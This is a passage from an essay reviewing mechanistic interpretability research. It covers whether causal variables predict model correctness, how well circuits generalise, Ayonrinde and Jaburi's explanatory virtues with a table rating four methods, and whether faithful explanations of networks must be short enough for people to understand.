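Part of the gain might come from averaging over several sentences, which the other methods don't do. A fairer test of the variables is to train the same kind of probe on the causal variable and at the last word. The probe on the causal variable scored 81% against 61% when the names came from another language, and 69% against 63% when the price questions were in a different format. In the multiple-choice and instruction tasks there was almost no difference, perhaps because the variable was at the last word anyway. This supports the idea that causal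 variables are more reliable, although by less than the best scores suggest.

Huang and colleagues also found that variables with a higher IIA usually predicted correctness better, until IIA came close to 100%. Some variables in early layers had a high IIA but predicted correctness poorly, probably because the model computes them easily even when it later goes wrong. Huang and colleagues therefore suggest choosing, among variables with similar IIA, the one that best predicts correctness. This would be a useful second test, but a real early step could fail it just because the model seldom gets that step wrong.

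The experiment predicts whether an answer is right, which is much less than predicting everything the model will do. It also used only linear maps, so it doesn't show whether a contrived map would have predicted worse. The maps that failed on new names in Pythia are better evidence that contrived maps predict worse.

A circuit found with photographs of crocodiles on land may work poorly for crocodiles in water, according to *Certified Circuits* (2026). Its method finds circuits that are smaller and work better on unfamiliar data, so brevity and prediction can improve together. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) reports that models generalise better between two formats when the same units handle both. The paper does not yet explain why this happens or link the units to an algorithm.

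*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) argues that the field lacks a coherent theory of when a claim about one model should hold for another. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) recommends that researchers state exactly which quantity a method is meant to measure and check that their causal evidence is strong enough to support the claim.

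### Judging explanations by several virtues

Two research groups have published explanations of the same network that both seemed valid but contradicted each other. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use this case to argue that researchers need agreed reasons for preferring one explanation to another. They collect a dozen or so "explanatory virtues" from the philosophy of science, meaning properties that make an explanation more likely to be true, and regard three of these as the most important:

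- Simplicity, which they would measure by description length or by the shortest program that generates the explanation. Counting the things that an explanation mentions is a weaker measure.
- Fruitfulness, which is the probability that the explanation gives to data that were not available when someone proposed it.
- Being hard to vary, which means that no small edit to the explanation would improve its score, where

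score = log(probability of the known data, given the explanation) − complexity of the explanation

With logarithms to base 2 and complexity in bits, this is the compression formula with the sign reversed, so a higher score means a shorter total length for the explanation and whatever it leaves unexplained. For example, listing the 24 inputs containing a 2 on which the running-parity program fails would correct it. Each exception takes about six bits to specify, so the corrected program scores about 145 bits worse than the equality algorithm, which needs no exceptions.

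An explanation has another virtue, co-explanation, when it connects several observations. If an explanation implies that two units are always equal but not whether they are 0 or 1, each unit's value has probability ½. The two values together also have probability ½, instead of the ¼ they would have if they were unrelated, so the explanation saves one bit.

*Evaluating Explanations* rates four kinds of method by these standards:

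| Method | Main strengths | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping similar inputs or activations | Testable, and as simple as the researcher likes | Does not describe causes |
| Sparse autoencoders | Testable, and judged on new data | Researchers can keep adding features without a clear reason |
| Circuits tested by causal abstraction | Testable, and accurate under interventions | Seldom connect different tasks or use general laws |
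| Compact proofs | Reward accuracy, precision and simplicity together | Nobody yet knows how to scale them to much larger models |

The ratings are judgements about how researchers currently use each method, and Jaburi has co-written work on compact proofs, the method rated highest. The criticism of causal abstraction fairly describes current practice, since most studies explain one task at a time. But the definition allows researchers to look for a variable that several tasks share. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves mention induction heads, parts of transformers that seem to help with many tasks.

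It is also doubtful that simplicity makes an explanation of a network much more likely to be true. In the XOR network with two interchangeable units, for example, the shorter explanations were the false ones. Fruitfulness is a better safeguard there, if the new data include both new interventions and new inputs.

### Whether a person has to understand it

Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that the best explanation depends on the reader's concepts and goals. Someone who wants to make a crude change to a model needs less detail than someone who wants to guarantee its behaviour. But their test of explanatory faithfulness compares an explanation only with the network's activations, so in their view the reader affects which explanation is best but not whether it is faithful.

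This seems the right way to divide the question. Suppose a reader can follow a causal model only after getting more paper to work through it. It is more natural to say that the model was correct all along and has become useful to that reader than that it has only now begun to explain the network. But explaining is also something people do for one another, and a person who hands over a billion equations has not done that. Explaining in this second sense requires that the other person understand, so a copy of the network can match it perfectly and still be a useless answer.

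Some networks may have no faithful description short enough for anyone to read. Suppose a network has memorised a random yes or no for each of a million inputs. There are 2^1,000,000 possible tables of answers, but fewer than 2^999,990 descriptions shorter than 999,990 bits, so fewer than one table in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits. Language models also store facts that follow no rule, such as people's birthdays, and no causal model that includes them all can be very short.

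A short model can still describe how the network uses such a table without listing its contents. Similarly, Huang and colleagues had no account of how Llama answers multiple-choice questions about law or algebra, so they used only the format the questions share. This still helped predict Llama's mistakes when they added distracting text. Researchers can also divide a large model into parts and study the ones they need. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) propose restructuring networks into simpler parts without changing what they compute, and derive a condition under which shortening the description of the parts guarantees a more concise explanation that is also closer to human concepts. Dividing a model helps less if its parts all affect one another, because a reader then can't understand one part without the rest.

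Even a short model may be hard to understand, because it could have a variable that matches no human concept. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a concept "alien" if a network relies on it and no amount of teaching or translation would make it intelligible to humans. They conjecture that people could understand most, or even all, of what matters in a network's behaviour, given enough time and good tools. They offer no argument for this and ask others to prove or refute it. They say that if even the weaker version is false, researchers in mechanistic interpretability should consider changing direction.

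Computers could also use a causal model that is too large for people to read. A program could search it for the variable that produces an unwanted answer, predict the effect of changing that variable, and test the prediction on the network. This would give people much of the control that interventionists want from an explanation. But the network is already a causal model that a computer can run, so the large model would be useful only if it made such searches faster or more reliable. People would still have to tell the program what to look for. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, warn that the gap between what AI models can do and what researchers understand about them may widen as models grow, which would make it harder to know what to look for.
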